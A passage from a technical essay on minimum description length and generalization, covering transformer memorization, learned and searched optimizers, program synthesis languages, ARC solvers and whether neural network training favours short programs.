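$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G(D)^{\beta}\bigr).$$

ΔL(D) is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the two predictors' Kolmogorov complexities. The constants α, β and γ are included because a network learns less from each additional step and may penalize complexity less sharply than an ideal code would. With α = 0 and β = 1, η would essentially be the difference between two two-part codes.

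Wurgaft and colleagues estimated K_M and K_G by compression. For each predictor, they compressed the code together with any stored data, such as the table of training urns, using four standard compression programs, and took the smallest result. K_M therefore grows with the number of tasks, while K_G need not.

They then chose α, β and γ to match the transformers' predictions on 80% of the combinations of N and D, and tested the formula on the rest. They fitted 72 sets of these constants, each covering 11 training runs, across different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions. On average, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for linear regression, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for balls and urns, and reached an agreement of 0.92 for classification. Without α, the formula predicted that memorization would take over much too quickly.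 Without β, it penalized complexity far too heavily. Wider networks memorized more, and the formula matched this with a lower β, as if a larger network had a weaker length penalty.

This is strong evidence that something like a two-part code describes how these small transformers behave, but the measure of code length is weaker than the fit suggests. In three classification conditions, the compressed sizes of the two predictors were too similar to explain the results, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to make the formula work. They also excluded the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network, and fit the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. The researchers supplied both predictors, so the method could not discover a third strategy.

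### Why general learning can come first and then fade

In the parity example, more data favoured the general rule over the lookup table, but in these experiments more training can favour memorization. This is because a table of labels grows with every new label, whereas a list of tasks stops growing once it includes all D of them. After that, each further sequence from those tasks saves a few bits, and the total saving eventually exceeds the length of the list. In the same way, the pixel patterns in Marty and colleagues' second experiment saved more bits than it took to encode them.

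In the example with 2²⁰ rules, a list of D rules takes 20D bits. A learner that has the list accumulates log₂ D bits of surprise per sequence, while a general learner accumulates 20. Memorizing therefore saves 20 - log₂ D bits per sequence and, if all else is equal, gives the shorter description after 20D/(20 - log₂ D) sequences.

| Training tasks (D) | Length of the list, bits | Saved per sequence, bits | Memorizing wins after |
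|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 320 | 16 | 20 sequences |
| 1,024 | 20,480 | 10 | 2,048 sequences |
| 65,536 | about 1.3 million | 4 | about 330,000 sequences |
| 524,288 | about 10.5 million | 1 | about 10.5 million sequences |

Early in training, the general learner has the shorter description because it doesn't need a list of the training tasks, even though it predicts those tasks less well. More tasks delay the switch by making the list longer and by reducing what the list saves, so the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues derive this faster-than-linear growth from their formula and observed it in the balls-and-urns task. To observe the switch with 256 and 512 tasks, they extended training from 100,000 steps to 2 million and 10 million. At the highest numbers of tasks, the switch came later than the formula predicted.

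Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general solution. In their own runs, networks above the threshold moved closer to both predictors, but faster toward the memorizing one. This suggests that the threshold depends on how long the network trains. But if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers, ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

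Task variety thus favours general learners here, as it favoured inner search in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. But a learner can be general without an inner search. The generalizing predictor for urns only counts, whereas the memorizing predictor compares stored candidates with the evidence, which is closer to an inner search.

### Learned optimizers

In neural network training, an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients, which indicate how each weight affects the error, into changes to the weights. Most engineers use Adam or its variant AdamW, both designed by hand. Since an optimizer is a learning method, engineers can also meta-train one. A meta-trained optimizer is general if it works for networks much larger than those it was trained on.

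The largest attempt, VeLO, relied on task variety. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) reports that its meta-training used many highly diverse tasks and 4,000 months of computation on Google's TPU chips. VeLO outperformed Adam on many tasks, but *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that it failed to generalize to networks with more than 600 million parameters.

The Celo optimizer took only 24 hours to train on a GPU. It beat tuned standard optimizers on a range of new tasks but failed on very large ones. Its successor, Celo2, took 4.5 hours to train on four tasks, all of which involved classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. When used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task a million times larger, it performed at least as well as AdamW.

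Moudgil and colleagues varied the parts of Celo2 one at a time and measured the loss on a language model with 30 million parameters. The learned rule is a small network applied to each weight separately. The loss was 4.13 with 4 units per layer, 3.81 with 8, 3.86 with 16 and 3.87 with 32. A moderate size was best, and making the network too small raised the loss more than making it too large, in line with Binz and Schulz's results. Task variety had a larger effect. During meta-training, task augmentation randomly rescaled the weights of the networks being trained, so that four tasks provided a wider range of gradients. Without it, the loss rose from 3.81 to 4.42.

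Some of Celo2's generality comes from its designers, who scale every update to a standard size, leave the overall step size to the user, and add two components from hand-designed optimizers. Muon, a strong hand-designed optimizer, also uses one of these components. In one comparison, the only difference was that Celo2 used the learned rule to produce updates and Muon used a running average of gradients. Their final losses were 3.3559 and 3.3564, so the learned rule made almost no difference there. However, a version of Celo2 without the two components also trained a 124-million-parameter language model stably.

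*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also reports meta-training on four tiny image tasks, but its learned optimizers generalized less well across network sizes than strong hand-designed optimizers did. The paper attributes this to limited meta-training and predicts better results from parameterizations designed to carry over between sizes.

### Optimizers from program search

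In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer written as ordinary code, in a language with 45 mathematical functions. The search started from AdamW and repeatedly inserted, deleted or changed one statement, keeping programs that trained small networks well. It neither limited nor penalized program length, and by the end about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output. Chen and colleagues allowed these statements on purpose, because a mutation changes only one statement, and a useful change that requires several has to pass through stages in which some of them do nothing. A length penalty would discourage such stages, which may be one reason Lan and colleagues' search never built a stack.

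The shortening came afterwards. Chen and colleagues removed the statements with no effect, then those with very little, and simplified the rest by hand. This last stage reduced the program from twelve statements to six. The result, called Lion, keeps a running average m of the gradients g and computes

$$u = \mathrm{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g.$$

Every weight changes by the same amount, apart from a standard term that shrinks the weights, and the gradients determine only the direction of each change. Chen and colleagues say their intuition is that simpler programs are more likely to generalize. They saw no loss of quality when they shortened the program, which shows that the extra statements were unnecessary but not that removing them made the program more general.

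Chen and colleagues relied mainly on tests with larger tasks to select programs that generalize. During a search, scores on the small tasks often kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. This happened early in half of 50 runs. Searches in which it happened late found better programs, so the researchers tested the candidates on a series of increasingly large tasks and kept only those that continued to beat the baseline.

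Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computation for one kind of pretraining by up to a factor of five. Its advantage shrank with small batches of data or strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images). On a language dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the standard optimizer, but they were slightly better at learning from an example in the prompt. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, says that transfer depends on whether the search tasks resemble full-scale training in their gradients, size and hardware limits. On this account, a short program has no general advantage if the search tasks don't resemble full-scale training.

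*OPTScientist* (2026) keeps candidate programs compact by writing them in a restricted language. A compiler rejects many invalid programs before training. The system can also revise the language during the search, which changes how long each candidate is.

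## Whether the programming language decides

Every search with a length penalty measures program length in a chosen language. The invariance theorem allows this choice to change the length of the shortest program by thousands of bits. The candidates in most of the examples so far differ by tens or hundreds of bits, so the language may determine which one the search selects.

### One task in two languages

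Two small languages, A and B, have eight instructions each, so every instruction takes 3 bits. In both, the output starts at 0, and LOOP returns to the start of the program if any input is left. Language A also has XOR, which reads the next input bit and flips the output if the bit is 1, and CLEAR, which sets the output to 0. Language B instead has COPY, which reads the next bit and makes it the output, NOT, which flips the output, and SKIP, which reads the next bit and skips one instruction if the bit is 0. The other instructions are not useful here.

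The task is parity, but in every training string the last bit happens to equal the parity.

| Program | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | XOR, LOOP (6 bits) | SKIP, NOT, LOOP (9 bits) |
| Last bit | CLEAR, XOR, LOOP (9 bits) | COPY, LOOP (6 bits) |

A length penalty selects the general solver, the parity program, in language A and the shortcut in language B. More strings of the same kind don't change either selection, but one counterexample among 500 strings adds about 9 bits to the shortcut's total, which puts the parity program ahead in both languages. The language matters most when both rules fit the data equally well.

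### Ranking programs that fit

In programming by example, a user gives a few inputs with the desired outputs, and the system finds a program that produces those outputs. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, fills in a column this way. Suppose a user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". One program that fits deletes the first four characters, and another keeps everything after the first space. On "Grace Hopper", the first program returns "e Hopper". If the language has shorter codes for numbered positions than for patterns such as "the first space", the wrong program is the shorter one. A second example would rule it out, but people use these tools to avoid typing examples.

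Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, note that choosing the shortest program that fits is common, and that other systems rank candidates with domain-specific rules. Rishabh Singh and Sumit Gulwani used machine learning to rank programs by features of both the programs and the data. Any ranking can serve as a code that gives higher-ranked programs shorter codewords, so learning to rank amounts to learning a reference language in which the programs people want are short.

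### More operators, more accidents

A richer language can express more correct programs, but also more wrong ones that fit the examples. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect by running five program synthesizers on 180 problems with six grammars. The smallest grammar allowed only equalities, and the largest allowed arbitrary integer arithmetic. Each problem asked for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a program's loop repeats. The synthesizer proposes a condition that fits its examples, and a checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, which the synthesizer adds to its examples before trying again.

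With a richer grammar, every tool failed on some problems it had solved with a simpler one. When the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, for instance, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems. Padhi and colleagues recorded every guess of another tool, LoopInvGen. In 67% of the cases where a richer grammar slowed it down, it needed the same number of rounds as before, so the main cause was the larger number of programs to search. In 27%, it needed more rounds because more of its guesses fitted the examples by accident. On one problem, it took 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar of inequalities, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with arbitrary arithmetic.

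Padhi and colleagues also prove that, for any number of examples m, any sufficiently expressive grammar and any synthesizer of this kind, there is some problem that the synthesizer cannot solve with only m examples. Their practical remedy is to search several grammars in alternation. A version of LoopInvGen that did this was on average five times faster than the winner of a 2018 competition and solved more problems. Alternation lets the search reach programs with simple operators earlier, much as assigning long codewords to rare operators does.

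The checker in these experiments eventually rejects every wrong guess, so overfitting only wastes time. A system with only the user's examples would instead return the wrong program.

### What counts as one unit of length

Inductive logic programming searches for sets of if-then rules that cover the positive examples of a concept and exclude the negative ones. *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) presents MaxSynth, which minimizes the number of literals (single conditions or conclusions) in the rules plus the number of examples the rules get wrong. The comparison system, Popper, rejects any program that covers a negative example.

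MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of 42 tasks and significantly less accurate on four. Most of MaxSynth's gains came from tasks with wrong labels. On one game task with 30% noise, it scored above 90%, while Popper and an older system, Aleph, scored below 55%. This is good evidence that trading program length against errors prevents a search from fitting noise.

On another game task, which had no noise, the same trade led to a less accurate program. MaxSynth chose a program with five literals that got two training examples wrong, for a total of 7. Popper found one with 11 literals and no errors. The longer program was right on all the test examples and the shorter one on 75%. If each error had counted as four literals, the longer program would have had the lower total, 11 against 13. The MDL principle doesn't require a literal and an error to count equally. Hocquette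 and colleagues chose the equal weighting, and they note that other weights would fit their method.

*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) replaces these counts with the length of an actual message. Its code gives shorter codewords to more general conditions. A condition that accounts for a quarter of the known facts takes 2 bits, and one that accounts for a sixty-fourth takes 6. The message must also specify which of the cases covered by the rules are in the training data, which penalizes rules that cover too much.

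That last term matters most when every example is positive. The rule "everything is true" then makes no errors and is as short as a rule can be, so it is the best program under the simple count. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases and ten positive examples. Picking out the ten takes about 78 bits under "everything is true" but only about 17 under a rule that covers 20 cases. The more specific rule therefore gives a shorter total description if it is less than about 60 bits longer than "everything is true".

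The choice of code mattered most when the training data carried the least information. An approximate version of the new code was 9.2 percentage points more accurate than the simple count with only positive examples, and 25.9 points more accurate with only negative examples. Accuracy did not differ significantly on 30 standard tasks or on noisy ones. To test the preference for general conditions on its own, Sharma and colleagues also gave all conditions codewords of equal length. This lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with a single training example and made no significant difference with more.

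Hocquette and Cropper compared seven scores on more than 1,000 tasks in over 20 domains. They extended Popper to find the best possible program under each score, with no time limit, so that an incomplete search could not explain a poor result. No score was best everywhere. MDL and plain training error did best overall, but MDL did poorly with few positive examples. Breaking ties in favor of the smaller program sometimes improved accuracy on new cases and sometimes reduced it.

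Training error alone did as well as MDL, but each task came with fixed limits on the form of the rules, which were the same for all seven scores. When people have already narrowed the language to plausible programs, a further preference for short ones makes less difference.

### Programs that swell

In genetic programming, which applies a genetic algorithm to programs, the candidates tend to grow much faster than their scores improve unless the search limits or penalizes size. Practitioners call this bloat. Much of the extra code has no effect, like the idle statements in Chen and colleagues' optimizers. One explanation is that idle code protects a program by making a random change less likely to hit a part that matters.

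*Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming* (Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva, 2010) starts from evidence that eliminating bloat does not necessarily eliminate overfitting, or vice versa. Removing idle code, for example, cannot improve accuracy on new cases, because a program with 70 useless statements gives exactly the same answers as its trimmed version. The idle code lengthens the program but does not change K(f), the complexity of the function the program computes. A penalty on written length saves time and memory here, but it affects generalization only when it changes which function the search returns.

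### Languages that grow

A search system can also extend its own language. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) summarizes how one such system, DreamCoder, alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, it solves tasks using a search guided by a neural network. In the sleep phase, it looks for routines that would shorten the solutions found so far and adds them to a library.

Suppose ten solved tasks all contain the same 40-bit routine. Storing it once under an 8-bit name reduces the total from 400 bits to 120. The name uses up 1/256 of the available codewords, which lengthens every other instruction by only about 0.006 bits. A new task that needs the routine twice and 20 bits of other code now takes 36 bits instead of 100, and Levin search would reach its solution about 2^64 times sooner.

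A library stores whatever recurs across the training tasks. A shortcut that the tasks share gets a short name, which makes it more likely to be selected on later tasks. If many tasks need a search over alternatives, a search routine also gets a short name, and a program with an inner search then takes only a few more bits than one without.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines library learning with a language model that proposes programs. The model also writes a readable name and description for each new routine, which helps it use the routine later. With such a model, a routine's effective length depends on both the number of symbols in its name and how easily the model can predict when to call it.

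### Two ways of counting bits on the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle gives a few input grids with their output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Two systems attempt these puzzles by minimizing description length, but they use very different languages.

Ferré's MADIL uses patterns to take grids apart and put them together. One pattern splits a grid into a background color and the rest, another splits a shape into a color and a mask, and others find objects or symmetries. One half of a model decomposes the input, and the other half builds the output and can refer to parts of the input. In one puzzle, the model builds the output by taking a shape from one corner of the input, recoloring it to match the input's dividing lines and reflecting it in both directions.

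Encoding a 10-by-10 grid cell by cell takes about 348 bits, including 15 for its dimensions. If the grid contains one shape on a plain background, encoding it as two colors and a mask with one bit per cell takes only about 122. Any part of the output that the model can compute from the input takes no bits. Describing the model takes bits to state its number of symbols, identify it among all models of that size, and fill in its constants and variables. With only about three examples per puzzle, the right model would often save fewer bits on the data than it takes to describe, so Ferré multiplies the bits for the data by 100.

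CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe, starts with a new neural network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The network turns a block of random numbers, z, into colors for every grid, including the missing answer. Training adjusts both the network's weights and the distribution of z to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}[\,q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\,] + \text{surprise at the known grids},$$

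where p is a standard normal distribution and q is the learned one. The KL term is the same kind of charge that Binz and Schulz applied to weights, but here it applies to z. When training ends, the system reads off the grid that the network has put in the empty place.

| | MADIL | CompressARC |
|---|---|---|
| Length term | Symbols, constants and variables in the model | Information in z |
| Error term | Remaining bits in the grids, times 100 | Surprise at the known grids |
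| Free of charge | The patterns and functions | The design of the network and its 76,000 weights |
| Training puzzles solved | 32.1% | 34.75% |
| Evaluation puzzles solved | 15.1% | 20% |

CompressARC leaves its weights out of the description length, which is a large omission. Seven known grids of 10 by 10 cells take about 2,300 bits uncompressed, so 76,000 weights have ample room to store them. Liao and Gu call it "somewhat reckless" to leave the weights out. The network's design is the main thing preventing memorization. It treats all colors, all examples and all rotations and reflections of a grid alike, so any information that singles out one of them has to come through z, where its bits are counted. In a puzzle about coloring boxes by their position, the trained z contained the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colors to directions, which is close to how a person would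 state the rule.

The barrier is imperfect, however. In another puzzle, the information in one part of z dropped sharply during training while the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe the weights had memorized that information.

They also designed the network's layers with the training puzzles in mind, and they attribute its abilities to particular layers. It can crop grids, fill in gaps and connect dots, but it cannot count, rotate shapes or simulate an agent. A standard image network trained on single puzzles solved 0.75% of them. That network lacked both the special layers and the penalty on z, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

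MADIL's failures also trace back to its language. On the evaluation puzzles, it found 69 models that fitted all the examples, and 57 of them were right on the test grids. That is a good rate for so few examples, and it supports the general-solver view where people have built a suitable language. Among the training puzzles, most of the models that fitted the examples but failed the test had split the grids wrongly and compensated with a contrived expression. Ferré thinks the code should give such expressions longer descriptions. MADIL could not solve many other puzzles because its language has no conditionals or recursion and lacks concepts such as "adjacent to".

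Liao and Gu also found it helpful to weight the error term above the KL term, so both systems give fit more weight than a plain two-part code would. Zhu and Srebro called for a heavier length penalty, but they analyzed large samples with noisy labels. ARC puzzles have almost no noise and very few examples, so an unweighted code is more likely to select a model that is too simple.

These scores are low by current standards. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, though only after training on vast amounts of data. CompressARC is interesting because it solves a fifth of the evaluation puzzles, in about 20 minutes each, with no training data except the puzzle it is solving.

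### When a language model proposes the programs

Other ARC systems use language models to write programs. Ferré describes how Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Berman had models write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, ran them on the examples, and asked the models to revise the most promising ones. Greenblatt's system solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles and Berman's 58.5%.

Searches of this type give program length little weight. FunSearch, described in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023), prompts a language model with some of the best programs so far to produce a better one. It favors high-scoring programs for these prompts and, among programs with the same scores, shorter ones. Its successor, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), edits much larger pieces of code. AlphaEvolve's score has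 no fixed length penalty, but users can add criteria, and a language model can grade candidates for qualities such as simplicity.

A strong preference remains even without a penalty. If the model writes a program with probability q, the search needs about 1/q attempts to get it, so the program has an effective length of -log₂ q bits. A conventional program of 300 tokens (words or word fragments), each predicted with probability 0.95, has an effective length of 22 bits. A strange program of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has an effective length of 66 bits, so the model will write it about 20 trillion times less often, even though its text is much shorter.

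The model's training has therefore taken over the role of the reference language. Code that resembles what people have written gets a short description, which favors general solutions, since programmers usually write functions to handle more than three cases. Common mistakes and familiar shortcuts also get short descriptions. Nobody can inspect this encoding as they can a list of instructions, and it changes with each new model and each rewording of the prompt.

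The choice of language also affects what we can conclude from a short program. The Occam bound requires fixing the code before seeing the examples. If a model trained on a puzzle's solution, or on a close copy, it can encode that solution in only a few bits, and the short length is no evidence that the model could solve a new puzzle. Ferré worries that systems trained on millions of artificial ARC puzzles might retrieve an answer rather than work it out.

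### Where the inner search came from

Several of these systems search whenever they run a selected program, but in most of them the language supplies the search. Popper and MaxSynth run their rules in Prolog, whose interpreter tries one rule after another until it finds a proof. The rules contain no code for this search, so it adds nothing to their description length. When MADIL applies a model to a new grid, it generates up to 100 ways of decomposing the grid and keeps the three with the shortest descriptions. Ferré wrote both this inner search and its explicit score, and every model uses the same ones.

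FunSearch divided the work similarly when it looked for cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. The researchers wrote a program that adds one point at a time, always taking the permitted point with the highest priority. FunSearch supplied only the function that computes the priorities, much as training supplies only the evaluation of positions in many chess programs.

On some mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that themselves search for a better construction within a fixed time limit, starting from the best one found so far. Here the outer search did select code for an inner search. The researchers had asked for programs of this kind, and search methods also have short description lengths under a language model because its training data contain so many of them. The programs looked for constructions that scored well on the researchers' own measure, so they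 are examples of selected inner search, but not of search for a goal that nobody asked for.

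## Whether neural network training finds short programs

Nearly every argument so far concerns the program with the lowest score, which neural network training may never find. Standard training has no term for description length, and gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it can settle on a network whose score is far from the lowest. Training will produce a short program only if something else in the process favors one, or if someone adds a length penalty that gradient descent can optimize.

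### Weight size as a stand-in for length

Most engineers penalize the size of the weights through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In its basic form, this amounts to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss. According to *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), minimizing this sum also minimizes an approximate description length if the weights follow a normal distribution.

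The approximation doesn't count a weight's digits, and even a small weight can store a long text in them. A weight below 0.1 with 1,000 arbitrary decimal digits holds about 3,300 bits, but if the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty on the weight's size is less than 0.01 bits.

Large weights can also have short descriptions. Schmidhuber's counting network has 100 weights of 1, whose squares sum to 100, yet a four-symbol program writes them all. In many networks, multiplying the weights leading into a unit by 10 and dividing those leading out of it by 10 changes the sum of squares but not the network's outputs.

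Weight size becomes a much better measure if the precision is fixed. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with weights restricted to multiples of a step δ up to some maximum. Such a weight holds only a few bits, so most of the information has to lie in which weights are nonzero. For any p of at least 1, Musat proves that

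$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\sum_i |\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because picking out one nonzero weight among many takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of how many there are. If the shortest program for a function has a million bits, the smallest network needs very roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the minimum size.

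Under these conditions, the best network with weight decay compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code. However, the strength of the decay has to match the length of that code, which nobody knows in advance. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds the best network.

Penalizing length directly creates a different problem, because gradient descent needs a slope to follow and length doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Lan and colleagues plotted three penalties around their correct network for aⁿbⁿ. The L1 and L2 penalties changed smoothly, but the network's length jumped up and down, since two nearly equal weights, written as fractions, can have codes of very different lengths. Their genetic search avoided this problem because it needed only each network's score.

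### A length penalty for Transformers

Shaw and colleagues looked for a penalty that gradient descent can minimize and that has guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest encoding of any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. This requires networks that can compute any computable function, and for each function f, some network that computes it must have a description of about K(f) bits.

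No single Transformer can do this, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited input length. Shaw and colleagues therefore define codes for a whole family of Transformers, with limits R on time and memory. The family is asymptotically optimal if, for all inputs X and labels Y,

$$L_R(Y \mid X) \le \min_f \bigl[K_R(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f)\bigr] + c.$$

L_R is the shortest total code at size R, K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program for f that stays within the limits, and c depends on neither the data nor R. As the limits increase, the right-hand side falls toward the Kolmogorov optimum.

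To prove that such codes exist, Shaw and colleagues turn a Transformer into an interpreter. They use ALTA, a compiler that converts symbolic programs into Transformer weights, to produce weights that simulate a general-purpose computer. Extra tokens before the input hold the program, one bit per token. The interpreter's weights are the same for every program, so the total description length is the program's length plus a constant.

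This code is useless for training because it rules out every network that isn't an interpreter. The trainable version gives each weight a probability distribution and penalizes its KL divergence from a prior, as Binz and Schulz did. Each group of weights shares one prior, an adaptive Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell curves whose positions, widths and proportions also change during training. If the weights in a group take only the values -1, 0 and 1, the mixture can narrow to three sharp peaks, and each weight then needs only enough bits to identify its peak.

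A prior shaped like a single bell curve encodes the sign of a weight less efficiently than one with two sharp peaks. Suppose the sign has to convey one bit. With the two-peaked prior, this takes one bit. With a standard normal prior and a normal distribution for the weight, it takes at least 1.7 bits to get the sign right 99.9% of the time, and more for greater reliability.

Shaw and colleagues prove that codes of this type can also be asymptotically optimal. Their construction uses the same weights in every layer. Without that sharing, their upper bound on the network's description length grows with the number of layers, even if the network runs the same program.

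### Parity from two starting points

The trainable penalty was tested on parity, with 100,000 training strings of 1 to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. A correct network was also built by hand using ALTA. It has 42 layers and handles one position per layer, flipping a running bit if that position holds a 1.

| Starting weights | Objective | Network, bits | Training labels, bits | Accuracy, training strings | Accuracy, longer strings |
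|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | With length penalty | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | With length penalty | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built network's total code was about 3,200 times shorter than the trained network's, so the objective overwhelmingly favored the general solver. Gradient descent with Adam, starting from random weights, did not come close to that solver. The trained network's code was 28 times longer than the roughly 100,000 bits needed to send the 100,000 labels without a model. Plain stochastic gradient descent did even worse, needing 158,000 bits for the labels alone.

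Shaw and colleagues suspect that the long codes are partly due to a collapse of the learned prior, which appeared in a smaller experiment. The task was to copy four bits through a network with 16 hidden units. A hand-built solution took 99 bits in total, while the best network trained from random weights took 337. With the heaviest weighting of the length term, the network shrank to about 3 bits and got only 54% of the answers right. The peaks of the learned prior had merged into one broad hump, so the main advantage of a mixture was lost.

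The objective ranked the correct solution first, but training did not find it, as with Lan and colleagues' network for Dyck-2. The hand-built network proves that a much shorter code exists, though perhaps not the shortest. Shaw and colleagues did not explore starting distributions exhaustively, so another procedure might succeed. But their results are strong evidence against assuming that gradient descent will find a short program just because the loss rewards one.

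### How much weight space a function fills

Training might favor short descriptions even without a penalty. *From SLT to AIT*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, gives the analogous argument for programs. If a program needs only the first l bits of an L-bit string and ignores the rest, the remaining bits can be anything. So 2^(L-l) of the 2^L possible strings run this program, a fraction of 2^(-l). Choosing a string uniformly at random therefore favors short programs exactly as a length penalty would.

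The parameter-volume argument relates a function's description length to the share of weight space it fills. If a function requires ten weights to be correct to 8 bits each and leaves the others free, it fills about 2^(-80) of that space. A function that requires 100 such weights fills about 2^(-800). If both fit the data, training from a random starting point is then far more likely to end at the first function.

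*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made this case for neural networks, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested it on functions that return 0 or 1 for each of the 128 strings of seven bits. There are 2^128 of these functions. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when the sequence contains many repeated patterns. In earlier work on such networks, the probability P(f) of a function stayed below a limit of the form

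$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where K̃(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants.

Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias in one type of network by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple target functions, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked randomly among the 2^64 functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

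Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was still too weak, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Complex functions together hold most of the total probability unless the probability of each function falls as fast as the number of functions rises.

Mingard and colleagues changed the bias and saw generalization change with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They also cite a comparison in which gradient training found functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling. But the strongly biased networks most often learned a function that fitted all 64 training inputs and was simpler than the target. That is a shortcut in Yang and colleagues' sense, so the same bias supports both views.

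The formula sets only an upper limit on how common a function can be, so complex functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. The Lempel–Ziv measure also differs from program length. A short program can fill a table with pseudorandom digits that score as complex on this measure, and according to the 2018 paper, networks should not be expected to predict such digits. Finally, Shaw and colleagues' networks failed on longer strings, and a table of seven-bit strings contains no information about those.

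### The local learning coefficient

Sampling random weights is hopeless for a large language model, but one can estimate the volume around the weights that training has found. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how this volume shrinks as one demands more accuracy. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

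$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where c is a constant, m is a whole number and λ is the local learning coefficient. Taking logarithms gives a code length of about λ log₂(1/ε) bits for specifying weights that are good enough.

In a network with only two weights and a tolerance ε of about one in a million, or 2^(-20), both weights matter if the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², so λ is 1 and the code takes about 20 bits. If the extra loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect, so λ is 1/2 and the code takes 10 bits. If it is w₁⁴, the first weight also needs less precision, so λ is 1/4 and the code takes 5 bits. A conventional statistical model with d parameters always has a λ of d/2, but λ can be much smaller in a neural network, so a network with billions of weights can have a comparatively short description.

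Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that some two-part code for n data items exceeds the ideal length by λ log n, plus smaller terms. The coefficient λ thus determines how long the model's description is. They then tested this on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters and were saved at many points during training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ reached that loss with less rounding, and the relation was almost linear over much of training (R² = 0.98).

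This agreement is reassuring because the two measurements are independent, but it doesn't show that training minimizes length. The coefficient rose during training, so the models took more bits to describe as they learned. The estimates are also sensitive to technical settings and probably differ from the true values. And because the coefficient describes only the neighborhood of one solution, it doesn't show whether a much shorter solution exists elsewhere, as one did for parity.

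The loss in this definition is an average over the training distribution, so a shortcut can have a low coefficient. Goodfire uses a stricter volume that includes only weights whose predictions match those of a chosen predictor on every possible input. For a learner that averages over all weights, the total surprise over n labels is at most

$$\text{the predictor's surprise} + n\varepsilon + \log_2 \frac{V_{\text{all}}}{V_\varepsilon},$$

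where V_all is the volume of all allowed weights, V_ε is the volume of those that match to within ε bits per label, and the predictor can be any function the network can compute. The bound holds even if the new inputs are nothing like the old ones. However, the learner it describes updates on every new label, and a network whose weights no longer change could repeat the same mistake forever.

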